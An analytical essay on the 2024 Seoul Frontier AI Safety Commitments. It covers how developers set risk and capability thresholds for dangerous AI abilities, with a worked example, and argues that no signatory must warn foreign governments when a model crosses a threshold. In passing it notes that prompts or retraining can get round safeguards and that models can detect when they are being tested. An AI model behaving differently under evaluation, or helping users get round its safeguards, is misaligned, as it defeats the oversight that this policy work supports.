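# The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments: risk thresholds and the missing duty to inform foreign governments

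## The 2023 background: summits, safety frameworks and early promises to inform governments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises about the most advanced AI models. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, agreed to them on 21 May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, and four more had joined by February 2025. Each company agreed to set a threshold in advance for intolerable risk from its models, and to hold back any model whose risk it could not bring below that threshold. Each also agreed to share sensitive details with "trusted actors", including the government of the country where it is headquartered. No company promised to warn any other country when a model reaches the threshold. This omission affects nearly every country, because epidemics and cyberattacks cross borders easily and only six countries are home to a signatory.

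Much of the thinking behind the Seoul text, and most of its vocabulary, dates from 2023.

### Frontier models, tests and thresholds

The signatories accepted a definition of frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has the full wording in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Because the definition depends on what other models can do, an unchanged model can be at the frontier one year and behind it the next. Engineers make these models by training a very large network on text and other data, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the output is good. They don't program each ability individually, so they have no complete list of what a model can do. The UK government warned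 in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide for AI companies, that developers often discover a capability only after release, when millions of people are already using the model.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests a model for abilities that could do serious harm, through misuse or by accident. A developer that wants to know whether its model would help a novice make a biological weapon can ask the model hard laboratory questions and compare its answers with those of working biologists. This costs little but measures only the model's knowledge. An uplift trial tests more directly whether the model would help a novice. The testers recruit people who have some scientific schooling but no experience of such work, and set them a harmless task that stands in for one step towards a weapon. Half of them can use only the internet, while the rest can also use the model. If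 experts grade the second group's work well above the first's, the difference is the uplift, meaning the help the model gave beyond what a determined person could have found without it. Anthropic ran uplift trials with novices on its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model, according to the December 2025 version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

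Such a trial yields a score, but somebody still has to decide how much uplift is too much. A threshold sets that limit in advance. OpenAI, for instance, sets one of its biological thresholds at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, measured against the tools available in 2021. This is a capability threshold, because it describes something a model can do. A risk threshold would instead give the likelihood and severity of a harm, such as a one-in-a-million chance each year of an attack that kills thousands. Capability thresholds are easier to test, though not easy. British officials wanted thresholds specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met one. Two laboratories probably wouldn't agree on what counts as "meaningful" without much more detailed guidance.

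A mitigation is a safeguard that lowers the risk. In the biological case, a developer can train the model to refuse, run a second program that monitors conversations for weapons work, or guard the weights so that nobody can copy the model and remove the refusals. The risk that remains is called residual risk. A developer that trusts its safeguards may therefore consider a model tolerable even after it crosses a capability threshold. Because tests can miss things, the UK government suggested setting a lower "buffer" threshold below the dangerous level, and a cautious developer will treat a threshold as crossed when it cannot rule the capability out.

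### The first safety frameworks

A safety framework is the document in which a company sets out the severe risks it tests for, its thresholds, and what it will do if a model reaches them. METR, then called ARC Evals, introduced the idea in 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policy". The aim, according to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), was to keep protective measures ahead of whatever dangerous abilities the models have. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written by a participant in that early work, later described such promises as "if-then commitments". For example, if a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the developer must stop until it has strong safeguards in place. These commitments appeal to companies because they don't require agreement on how dangerous AI is or when the danger will arrive. Each company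 only has to say what it would do if a particular test came out badly.

Anthropic published the first company policy, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic admitted that the analogy is weak in one respect, because the highest biosafety levels cover existing pathogens while the higher AI levels concern systems that nobody has yet built. The company would have to act on many parts of the policy before anyone could reasonably specify the rest, which it called "building the airplane while flying it".

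In its proposal, METR asked how key stakeholders could verify that a developer was keeping its word, and where third parties could criticise. But the company still writes its own framework, picks the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result. A government therefore learns that a model has crossed a threshold only if the company tells it or if the government has tested the model itself.

### Whom the 2023 texts named

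Between July and early November 2023, the American and British governments, and then a larger group of states, produced several texts on who should be told about dangerous AI capabilities, each naming a different recipient.

The earliest of these came from Washington in July, when seven American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. The second, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), was to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" on subjects including dangerous or emergent capabilities. The commitment didn't specify which governments. The explanation below it said the companies would set up or join a forum for sharing information and standards, and would engage closely with "governments, including the U.S. government", and with civil society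 and academics, "as appropriate". A company could have briefed the British or Japanese government under this wording, but it could also have kept its promise without briefing either, because the text set no threshold or deadline and named no event that would require a company to contact a government.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, scored sixteen signatories (eight more had joined in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024) on what they had publicly disclosed by the end of 2024, and the average score was 54 percent. A company that briefed officials privately would get no credit for it, so the figure is better evidence of poor disclosure than of broken promises. The study also criticizes the White House for obtaining public commitments without creating a mechanism to monitor them, and that criticism is harder to answer.

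The British text was the most direct. Ahead of the summit that the UK was to host in November, the Technology Secretary asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, and they did so on 27 October, as the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023) records. The guide to emerging processes appeared the same day. It contains this advice to developers: "Inform relevant government authorities when a risk threshold has been met". They should describe their proposed mitigations at the same time, and inform governments again before deployment, once they had applied the mitigations and assessed the residual risk. (A "risk threshold" in the guide is any assessment result that triggers safety measures, and officials expected developers to tie it to capabilities.)

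The guide defines a relevant government authority as "a national government body or intergovernmental organisation with the appropriate mandate" to receive such information. This definition does not limit notice to the developer's own government, so a foreign safety agency or an international body would also qualify if it had the mandate. In October 2023 hardly any did, and the UK government conceded that states were still working out which institutions should take on this role. Officials also offered the guide only as a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies and warned readers not to treat it as mandatory policy.

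Three days later, on 30 October, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which provided for legally required reports, but only to the US government. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) told the Secretary of Commerce to require companies developing "dual-use foundation models" to report to "the Federal Government, on an ongoing basis". These are, roughly, large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order drew its authority from the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence.

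The duty depended on the size of the model's training run. Until the Commerce Department set other conditions, it applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies training such models had to report their training plans, their protection of the weights and the results of their red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Those results expressly included any testing of whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to obtain biological weapons. The company would therefore have had to report the result of the novice trial to the US government, whether or not it was alarming. Section 4.2 made no provision for passing that result on to another government. Its provisions on foreigners concerned information coming to the US government. American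 cloud providers were to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign person used their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity.

President Trump revoked the order, the only one of these texts with legal force, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). A further order that month directed officials to find actions taken under the Biden order that conflicted with the new policy, and to suspend, revise or rescind them (Federal Register, 2025). Wang and colleagues point out that the White House commitments survived.

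The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on a declaration, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and described many AI risks as "inherently international in nature". They only encouraged developers to provide "context-appropriate transparency and accountability" about plans to measure and mitigate harmful capabilities, and did not name anyone who should receive the information.

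A smaller meeting on the second day went further. Ten countries and the EU, without China, discussed testing with companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. According to the chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments saw a growing role for themselves in ensuring that frontier models developed in their countries underwent external evaluation. They would plan to share the outcomes "with other countries where the frontier AI model will be deployed", when this was safe, secure and appropriate.

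Of the 2023 texts, this came closest to cross-border disclosure, meaning notice to a government other than the developer's own. However, it covered only governments sharing the outcomes of external evaluations with each other. It gave a company no duty to act if its own tests showed that a model had crossed a threshold. A country where the model was not on sale would not be told either, even though a pathogen made with the model's help could still spread there. At the meeting, Britain also launched its AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, and promised to help other countries build the same ability.

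### The companies and governments at Seoul

The United Kingdom and the Republic of Korea jointly hosted the second summit six months later, on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day they announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) presented them as building on both the Bletchley agreements and the White House voluntary commitments, which nine of the sixteen signatories had already made.

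The hosts added to the list on 7 February 2025, days before the next summit, in Paris. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified the newcomers as NVIDIA, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI. Sorted by headquarters, the twenty signatories are:

| Home country | Signed in May 2024 | Added by February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA |
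| China | Zhipu AI | MiniMax, 01.AI |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | – |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | – |
| Canada | Cohere | – |
| France | Mistral AI | – |

Britain is not the home country of any of these companies. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is Californian. Britain therefore has no claim to information as a "home government" under the commitments, although it was one of the two governments that created them.

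Governments issued their own texts at Seoul, which are easily confused with the commitments the companies signed. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed on a declaration about international cooperation, with an annex on cooperation in safety science (*The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, published by the Australian government in 2024). The next day, ministers from a wider group adopted a separate statement. They also aimed to develop proposals on severe risks with companies, academics and civil society, for discussion before the French summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

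The companies are not parties to any of these statements, and no government is a party to the companies' commitments, so the thresholds and the promise to stop at them are the companies' alone. Zhipu AI of China and two companies from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, signed the commitments in May 2024, but neither country's government agreed to the leaders' declaration.

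## May 2024: the thresholds developers had to set and what they had to do on reaching them

The companies agreed to eight numbered commitments in Seoul. The first six cover how a company assesses severe risks, sets its thresholds and responds when a model reaches one, so they determine whether there is ever a threshold crossing to report. Commitments VII and VIII cover what companies tell outsiders. Each signatory also agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, showing how it had carried out the commitments.

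### The six commitments

Under commitment I, a company assesses the risks of its frontier models throughout their life cycle. It must always do so before deployment, but before and during training only "as appropriate", in the wording that AGORA reproduces. The assessment must cover the model's capabilities, the setting in which people will use it and how well the safeguards work. It should also draw on outside evaluations, for example by the home government, "as appropriate". A company could therefore wait until training is over to test a model, and might discover a dangerous ability only once the weights exist and a thief could copy them.

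Many specialists would, like the companies, put the most emphasis on testing before deployment. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts from government, business, academia and civil society in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average rating was 1.46 for testing before deployment, 0.83 for testing during training and 0.46 for testing before training.

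Commitment II is the longest, and the others depend on it. Each company must:

- set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company had adequately mitigated them;
- assess whether a model has breached them, and monitor how close it is to doing so;
- define them with input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate";
- align them with relevant international agreements to which its home government is party;
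- explain how it decided on them;
- give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk.

A note at the end of the document adds that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

A company that asked its home government for input on its thresholds could ignore the answer and still keep its promise, and it could also decide that asking was not appropriate. The document doesn't list the relevant international agreements. The Biological Weapons Convention is an obvious candidate, but it is a 1970s treaty between states and doesn't specify how much laboratory advice a chatbot may offer. Only the home government's treaties count, so another country cannot hold a company to an agreement that the company's own country never joined.

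The note on assessing breaches could have been the strictest requirement, but it doesn't specify who should be able to assess them, so a company can set a threshold that only it can check. In 2023 British officials had wanted several observers with the same information to reach the same answer. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, respondents agreed most strongly that external actors should be able to verify thresholds, with a score of 1.56.

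The promise to monitor how close a model is to a threshold is the only part of the six commitments that could produce an early warning. It works best when the threshold is a number, such as a score of 25 points, because a company can then report that a model scored 20. A company has no comparable way to report how close a model is to giving "meaningful" assistance.

Under Commitment III, a company has to describe how it will identify and apply mitigations, such as changing the model's behaviour or guarding unreleased weights. It does not have to name the mitigations in advance or state how well they must work.

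Under Commitment IV, a company must set out "explicit processes" for a model whose risks meet or exceed a threshold. Under those processes, it may develop and deploy the model further only if it assesses that the residual risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", if no mitigation can achieve this, the company has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls this a strong pre-commitment that puts preventing emergencies ahead of commercial pressure.

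The consequence is strong because it covers training as well as release. But the company that would lose the revenue also decides whether the condition holds, and no outside body has to confirm its decision. The commitment sets no deadline for that decision. It also does not expressly mention withdrawing a model that is already on sale, although a strict reader could treat continued sale as further deployment.

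Under Commitment V, a company keeps investing in its ability to carry out the first four, checks whether its mitigations are still adequate, adds more where necessary, and takes account of emerging standards and science. Under Commitment VI, it reviews its internal governance and assigns roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources, but it need not give anyone independent of management the power to stop a release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of the resulting frameworks against criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

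### What the companies decide for themselves

The commitments apply to "severe" risks but do not define severity, and companies have since defined it quite differently. OpenAI put severe harm at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while xAI's limit for misuse was more than a hundred deaths or over a billion dollars in damage, according to Stelling and colleagues. Most companies monitor two to four kinds of harm, usually including weapons and cyberattacks, but *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) identified eight, including discrimination and mass job displacement.

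The company also sets the threshold. For foreign governments, this is perhaps the most important thing the commitments leave open. Raman and colleagues point out that tolerance for risk varies between countries, and that infrastructure damage a rich country could recover from may be catastrophic in a poorer one. A threshold chosen in California may therefore be too high for people in Bangladesh or Kenya who use the model, or who don't use it but would suffer from an attack it made possible. The commitments don't entitle their governments to a say in where the threshold is set.

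The phrase "adequately mitigated" is also hard to apply, because the experts whom Schuett and colleagues polled agreed that it was still unclear which mitigations would be adequate for which level of capability (1.13). Raman and colleagues recommended that some thresholds ignore safeguards altogether. They argued that, as of early 2025, users could get round virtually all safeguards with cleverly designed prompts, or remove them by training the model a little more. Some specialists call a threshold that ignores safeguards a "red line". The Seoul commitments don't require any red lines, so a company may consider any ability tolerable, however dangerous, if it judges its own safeguards sufficient.

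The word "threshold" has two meanings in the document. In commitment II it is the point at which a risk would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, which suggests testing the model with its safeguards off. In commitment IV the residual risk has to stay below the threshold, so the company must measure it with the safeguards on. Schuett and colleagues, who faced the same difficulty, defined a capability threshold as a combination of capabilities and adequate mitigations, but warned that readers could take the term to mean capabilities alone. If it means capabilities alone, a company crosses the threshold and then applies its safeguards, whereas if it includes mitigations, a company with good safeguards never crosses it.

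### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

The note at the end of the commitments lets a company define its thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards, deployment setting or other factors. Most of the debate has been about the first two.

Raman and colleagues cite *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler and colleagues, 2024), which argued for defining thresholds primarily by risk. A risk threshold is more principled than a capability threshold because it concerns the harm itself. A model's ability to explain virology matters only to the extent that somebody might use it to hurt people, which depends on who has access, what else they need and what stands in their way. But nobody can estimate these things reliably, so the paper recommended using both kinds of threshold. A company first decides how much risk it will accept, then works out which capability would bring a model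 to that level, and bases its decisions mainly on the resulting capability threshold.

Estimates for rare catastrophes show how serious the drawback is. Raman and colleagues cite a study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which estimated that accidental releases from laboratories could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years. The upper figure is 23 times the lower one, and other specialists heavily contested the assumptions behind both. Estimates for AI models have far less history to draw on than those for laboratories, which have existed for well over a century.

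Capability thresholds avoid this problem, but they do not measure risk directly. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that a capability is a source of risk, not a risk in itself, so a test score cannot show how likely or severe the harm would be. The tests are also flawed, partly because models can detect when they are being tested.

Raman and colleagues preferred thresholds that were "good, not perfect", with a margin of safety. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they proposed treating a model as an intolerable risk if it raised an attacker's chance of success at any relevant stage of an attack, or the accuracy or completeness of the attack plan, by at least 25 percentage points. If testers compared people with experts instead, the model reached the limit when it brought a non-expert halfway to expert level and the gain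 was at least 10 points. They conceded that a novice's access to weapons knowledge might be tolerable if the novice had almost no chance of deploying a weapon, for instance because the materials were impossible to obtain. Because they lacked reliable estimates of that chance, they kept the threshold low.

### How one test result can be a crossing and not a crossing

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the 25-point limit, which comes from Raman and colleagues. Companies A and B have equally capable models, and each runs an uplift trial on novices with the safeguards off. In both trials, experts judge 10 percent of the plans workable when the novices had only the internet and 40 percent when they also had the model, an uplift of 30 points. Company A's capability threshold is 25 points, so it records that its model has crossed the threshold.

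Company B has a risk threshold. It will tolerate a model that adds no more than one expected death a year, after mitigation. To check this, B can use the formula with which Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, model the misuse of AI:

expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

The harm the model adds is the total harm with the model minus the total without it. B assumes that one novice attempts an attack every ten years, or 0.1 a year, that a novice with a workable plan has a 1 percent chance of obtaining the materials and carrying the plan out, and that a successful attack kills 10,000 people. It estimates that its refusals, monitoring and account checks keep nine in ten attackers from getting any help. Those nine have only the internet, with its 10 percent rate, while the tenth has the 40 percent rate, so the average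 is 13 percent.

| Invented figures | Internet only | Model without safeguards | Model with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers with a workable plan | 10% | 40% | 13% |
| Expected deaths per year | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Expected deaths added by the model | – | 3.0 | 0.3 |

B's model would be at three times the limit without safeguards, but the safeguards bring it below a third of the limit, so B records no crossing. Neither company has cheated or made a mistake. A may well apply the same safeguards as B and release its model on the same day, so the only difference is that A has a crossing on record.

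B's conclusion depends on figures the trial did not measure. If the safeguards stopped six attackers in ten instead of nine, the model would add 1.2 deaths a year and B would be over its limit. The same would be true if the safeguards worked as hoped but the chance of getting past the practical obstacles were 4 percent instead of 1 percent. A fourfold error would not be unusual in this field, where a single estimate can span a factor of 23.

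Anterola and colleagues also adjust the expected harm for how a model is released. They multiply it by a factor that equals 1 for public access through the company's servers, is lower for vetted users and can be higher for models with open weights, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. If B published its model's weights, the model would add about three deaths a year or more, and B would have to record that it had crossed the threshold, even though the model itself had not changed.

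Two companies that both use A's threshold can still disagree about whether a model has reached it. Suppose a smaller trial finds an uplift of 20 points, with a confidence interval (the range that probably contains the true figure) from 12 to 28. A company that uses the average would place the model under the 25-point limit, while one that uses the upper end would place it over. Raman and colleagues mention both methods and advise running a larger trial when the interval includes the threshold. The Seoul commitments contain no rule for such cases.

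Company B is also more open than any real signatory. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined expressed the developer's risk tolerance as severity multiplied by probability. Outsiders therefore can't redo the calculation to check whether a company that reports crossing no threshold has good safeguards or generous assumptions.

### No common trigger for a warning

Real companies differ in the same way. Anterola and colleagues compared their thresholds for cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" threshold describes what a model can do, such as automating an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model gives enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The same capability can therefore meet OpenAI's threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no cyber threshold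 for it to meet.

The commitments therefore supply no common trigger for a warning. Suppose the companies had also promised at Seoul to alert every government whenever a model crossed a threshold. A would have sent an alert and B would not, even though their models had the same ability. A health ministry that heard only from A might conclude that B's model was safer, but B's silence would be no evidence of that.

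Such a promise would also be most burdensome for the company with the strictest threshold, which gives every company a reason to choose a high or vague one. Anterola and colleagues describe the same pressure on safeguards, where a company that adopts weaker or less verifiable triggers forces its rivals to match it or accept a disadvantage. They propose common minimum thresholds, measured in a shared way, that companies could make stricter but not looser. Governments announced at Seoul that they would develop shared thresholds of their own. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that no authoritative and universally accepted set existed as of January 2026.

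### The case for leaving thresholds to the companies

Defenders of the Seoul approach can argue that in May 2024 nobody knew enough to set common thresholds, and that a number agreed then could have been badly wrong and hard to remove later. The companies made a similar point in the document, writing that their approaches might change given "the evolving state of the science" and that they would publish any changes with their reasons. The companies also had the models, the test results and many of the specialists.

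Later research supports much of this. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, found still no consensus in 2026 on the state of the art in modelling AI risk. Even two teams studying the same scenario can struggle to compare their results if they structure their models differently. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a common minimum threshold for biological weapons and found the evidence too thin to support any number, so it is hard to blame diplomats and company lawyers for not setting one two years earlier.

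But it doesn't follow that the companies should have set the thresholds alone. The experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey disagreed with that more strongly than with any other statement (−1.43). They also rejected having companies set thresholds for now and governments later (−1.03), which is close to the argument from evolving science. They didn't want governments to act alone either (−0.42), and preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics and affected people (1.08). Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive, and the survey didn't cover the whole field. Still, the main worry is reasonable. Most respondents thought conflicts of interest could influence how thresholds are set (1.54), and a company that sets its own threshold has an obvious conflict.

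Scientific uncertainty also excuses the lack of a common threshold for stopping more than the lack of one for notifying someone, because a needless halt can lose a company a product, while a needless notice takes up an afternoon of some officials' time. Crude triggers can be good enough for notices. President Biden's executive order was already using one, based on computing power, when the companies met in Seoul. The surveyed experts agreed that such a limit should not by itself determine whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20), but they moderately favoured notifying the government when a model exceeds it (0.65).

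Respondents were more supportive of notices about capabilities. They thought a company should inform the government (1.04) and an independent public body (1.16) if a model exceeds a capability threshold. Private-sector respondents supported informing the public body much less than everyone else did (0.5 against 1.33), so the hosts might have got fewer signatures for a stronger text. Such a text would not have required anyone to solve the technical problem of estimating risk, though. The companies could have agreed on one uplift test and one score at which to report the result, and each could still have made its own decisions about safeguards. If the reporting score had been 25 points, A and B would both have reported their scores of 30.

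## May 2024: whom the commitments required developers to tell

The companies' promises at Seoul about informing outsiders appear in half a line of the opening paragraphs and in the last two numbered commitments, VII and VIII. The companies did not agree to report test scores to anyone.

### The passages on disclosure

The numbered commitments follow a list of eight "current best practices" that the companies said they would implement. One is "to work toward information sharing". The list covers the eight White House commitments of 2023 in the same order, but this item is shorter. The White House version mentioned governments and dangerous capabilities, while the Seoul version doesn't specify what should be shared or with whom. A company could therefore meet it by telling a competitor about ways of tricking chatbots, or arguably just by holding a meeting about information sharing.

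In March 2025, the member firms of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, signed an agreement to share information, mainly with one another, about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. By contrast, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) later explained that a developer "may proactively brief" a government agency on a new capability, in an exchange that can be informal and depends on what both sides find useful.

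The Seoul list also calls for public reporting on a model's capabilities and limitations, which would reach foreign officials too. Under the White House commitments, companies agreed to publish such a report for every significant public release, but could leave out results on dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to publish. The Seoul list doesn't include these details, so it is unclear whether the reporting commitment covers models that a company keeps for its own use.

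In the first sentence of Commitment VII, the companies promise "public transparency" on how they implement commitments I to VI. They may withhold anything that would increase risk, or that would divulge sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", and each company makes that judgment itself. The exception for risk is sensible, because an account of exactly which laboratory steps a model explains well would help people who want to cause harm. But it is also likely to apply most often to the models that other governments would most want to know about.

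The second sentence, as reproduced by AGORA, covers information that a company has held back. It says companies "should still share more detailed information" with trusted actors, "including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate". This "should" is weaker than the "They will" that begins the numbered commitments, and "as appropriate" lets each company decide whether to give a briefing and how much to include. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, a news report on the announcement, said companies were expected to give more detail to trusted actors "like governments or appointed bodies". It omitted "home" and "as appropriate", so an official in Nairobi or Tokyo who read it could have believed that their own government was included.

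Commitment VIII is the only one of the eight that mentions governments without limiting the term to home governments. Under it, a company must explain "how, if at all," external actors, including governments, take part in assessing its models' risks, the adequacy of its framework and its adherence to that framework. A company that involves none of them can comply by saying so.

### Reports, evaluation details and warnings

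These passages conflate three kinds of disclosure that serve different purposes. In the earlier example, Company A's trial found an uplift of 30 points, against a threshold of 25.

A could publish a report on how it implements its framework, including which risks it tests for, who approves a release and what it changed this year. Outsiders can use this information to judge the company's habits, and it can wait for an annual report. A could also give officials the details of the evaluation, such as the tasks, the number of novices and the experts' grades, which specialists would need to check its conclusion. Or A could send a warning, which might be only a paragraph long, saying that the model reached the biological threshold on Tuesday, what the safeguards are, and that release is planned for March. A health or security agency needs the warning before March, while it can still alert hospitals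 or ask laboratory suppliers to check their orders more carefully.

| Disclosure | What the companies agreed to do | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on how the company implements its framework | Publish it, minus risky or commercially sensitive parts | The public | None |
| Details of an evaluation | Share unpublished details "as appropriate" | Trusted actors, including the home government | None |
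| Warning that a model has crossed a threshold | Nothing | Nobody | None |

Commitment VII arguably covers the crossing too. Commitment II obliges a company to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, so the result of that assessment could count as part of how the company implements commitment II. A would then have to publish the result or, if that were too risky, share it with trusted actors. This is a fair reading, and a conscientious company would probably adopt it, but it doesn't guarantee a timely warning. A could mention the crossing in a report eighteen months later, when the model had been on sale for a year, without missing a deadline. The only date the companies accepted was the French summit, by which they had to publish their frameworks.

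The instruction missing from the May 2024 commitments had a precedent in the British guide of October 2023, which advised developers to inform the relevant authorities when a model met a risk threshold and again before deployment.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a proposal dated June 2024, describes a system in which whoever finds a dangerous capability reports it to a central coordinator. The coordinator passes noteworthy reports to "defenders", who analyse them further and respond. The purpose is to give everyone as much time as possible. The Seoul commitments don't provide for such a coordinator or specify which office in a home government should receive a warning. The proposal was designed for US agencies, AI developers and other private companies, so adopting it would not by itself have got a warning to the British or South Korean government.

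NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides for a workshop at the US standards agency, distinguishes information sharing, an "ongoing exchange" of safety knowledge, from incident reporting, a "formal notification" to a designated government body. By these later definitions, the companies at Seoul promised some information sharing but no incident reporting.

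### Which government is the home government

The companies define a home government solely by where the organisation "is headquartered". Eleven of the twenty signatories are headquartered in the United States, three in China, and the other six in the United Arab Emirates, South Korea, Canada and France. The governments of the other 187 United Nations members are therefore not the home government of any signatory.

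The definition does not depend on where a company trains its model, where it stores the weights or where people use the product. An American company could train a model in a data centre abroad and sell it in a hundred countries, and the US government would still be its only home government. Governments at Bletchley had cared about where a company develops and deploys its model, and many more of them would have qualified under either test.

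Britain comes closest to having one through London-based Google DeepMind. The UK government listed "Google / Google DeepMind" as a single signatory when it announced the commitments, but the list in the document itself has only Google. DeepMind is arguably the organisation that matters, since the policy listed in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* is Google DeepMind's, not Google's. However, it is a subsidiary and did not sign separately. Its staff in London could therefore discover that a model had crossed a risk threshold without being required to tell the British government.

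The European Union is not a country, so it is nobody's home government either, and Mistral AI answers to Paris.

A company can also move its headquarters or have more than one. In September 2026 Cohere, the Canadian signatory, announced that it had agreed to combine with Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, and planned to have headquarters in both Toronto and Berlin, subject to regulators' approval. The definition assumes a single country, and the companies provided no rule for cases with two. Presumably both governments would count, which would make Germany the seventh home country.

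### A crossing at an American company

Suppose Company A has signed the commitments and has its headquarters in San Francisco. During training, an early version of its model scores 20 points. Company A has promised to monitor how close the model is to the threshold, so it should know the score, but it doesn't have to tell anyone.

Some weeks later the full trial gives 30 points, and A records a threshold crossing. A must now follow the process in its framework, but it has no obligation to contact Washington before release.

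The US government does have some claim to the details that A can't publish, such as which steps the novices managed only with the model's help. A should share these "as appropriate". If A thinks it should not brief the government until its safeguards are ready, it can wait. If it has already shown everything to an outside auditor, it could even argue that it has shared the details with a trusted actor and that involving the government would not be appropriate. This would be a poor way to treat the only recipient that the companies named, but officials would struggle to prove that it broke the promise.

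The governments in London, Seoul, Paris and Beijing are entitled only to what A tells the public. If A is forthcoming, it publishes a long report when it releases the model, and officials in all four capitals learn of the crossing from A's website at the same time as A's customers. If A is cautious, it may reason that announcing the crossing would tell would-be attackers which model to use. It could then rely on the exception for risk and publish only that it had tested the model and applied its framework.

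The safeguards might also fail. A would then shelve the model, keeping the most demanding promise in the document at real cost to itself. But the weights would still be on its servers, where a thief could copy them, and a competitor may well reach the same ability within a year. Foreign governments would have good reason to want to know about the model, but they would be less likely to find out than if A had released it, because there would be no product to test and probably no report on it.

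### The same crossing at a Chinese company

Company C is in Beijing, has also signed, and gets the same 30 points against the same threshold. China's government now has the claim to unpublished details, again only "as appropriate". C owes the United States only what it makes public, and the same is true of Britain and South Korea, which announced the commitments.

| Government | Crossing at an American company | Crossing at a Chinese company |
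|---|---|---|
| Washington | Unpublished details, "as appropriate" | Whatever the company publishes |
| Beijing | Whatever the company publishes | Unpublished details, "as appropriate" |
| London, Seoul and Paris | Whatever the company publishes | Whatever the company publishes |
| Any of them, as a prompt warning | Nothing | Nothing |

In practice, foreigners might know even less about C. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a safety framework by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Outsiders cannot tell what would count as crossing a threshold that has not been published.

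On the other hand, C might publish its model's weights. MLex describes 01.AI, one of the Chinese signatories, as a specialist in open-source models. American and British officials could then download the model and run the uplift trial themselves instead of relying on C's word. But by then everybody else could download it too, and C could not recall the copies.

Chinese law may entitle Beijing to more information than the commitments do. Since January 2023, providers of deepfake services have had to report illegal or harmful content to the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and other departments, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). That rule applies to existing content, so it would not cover a laboratory finding about what a model could help someone do.

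### How far the wording stretches

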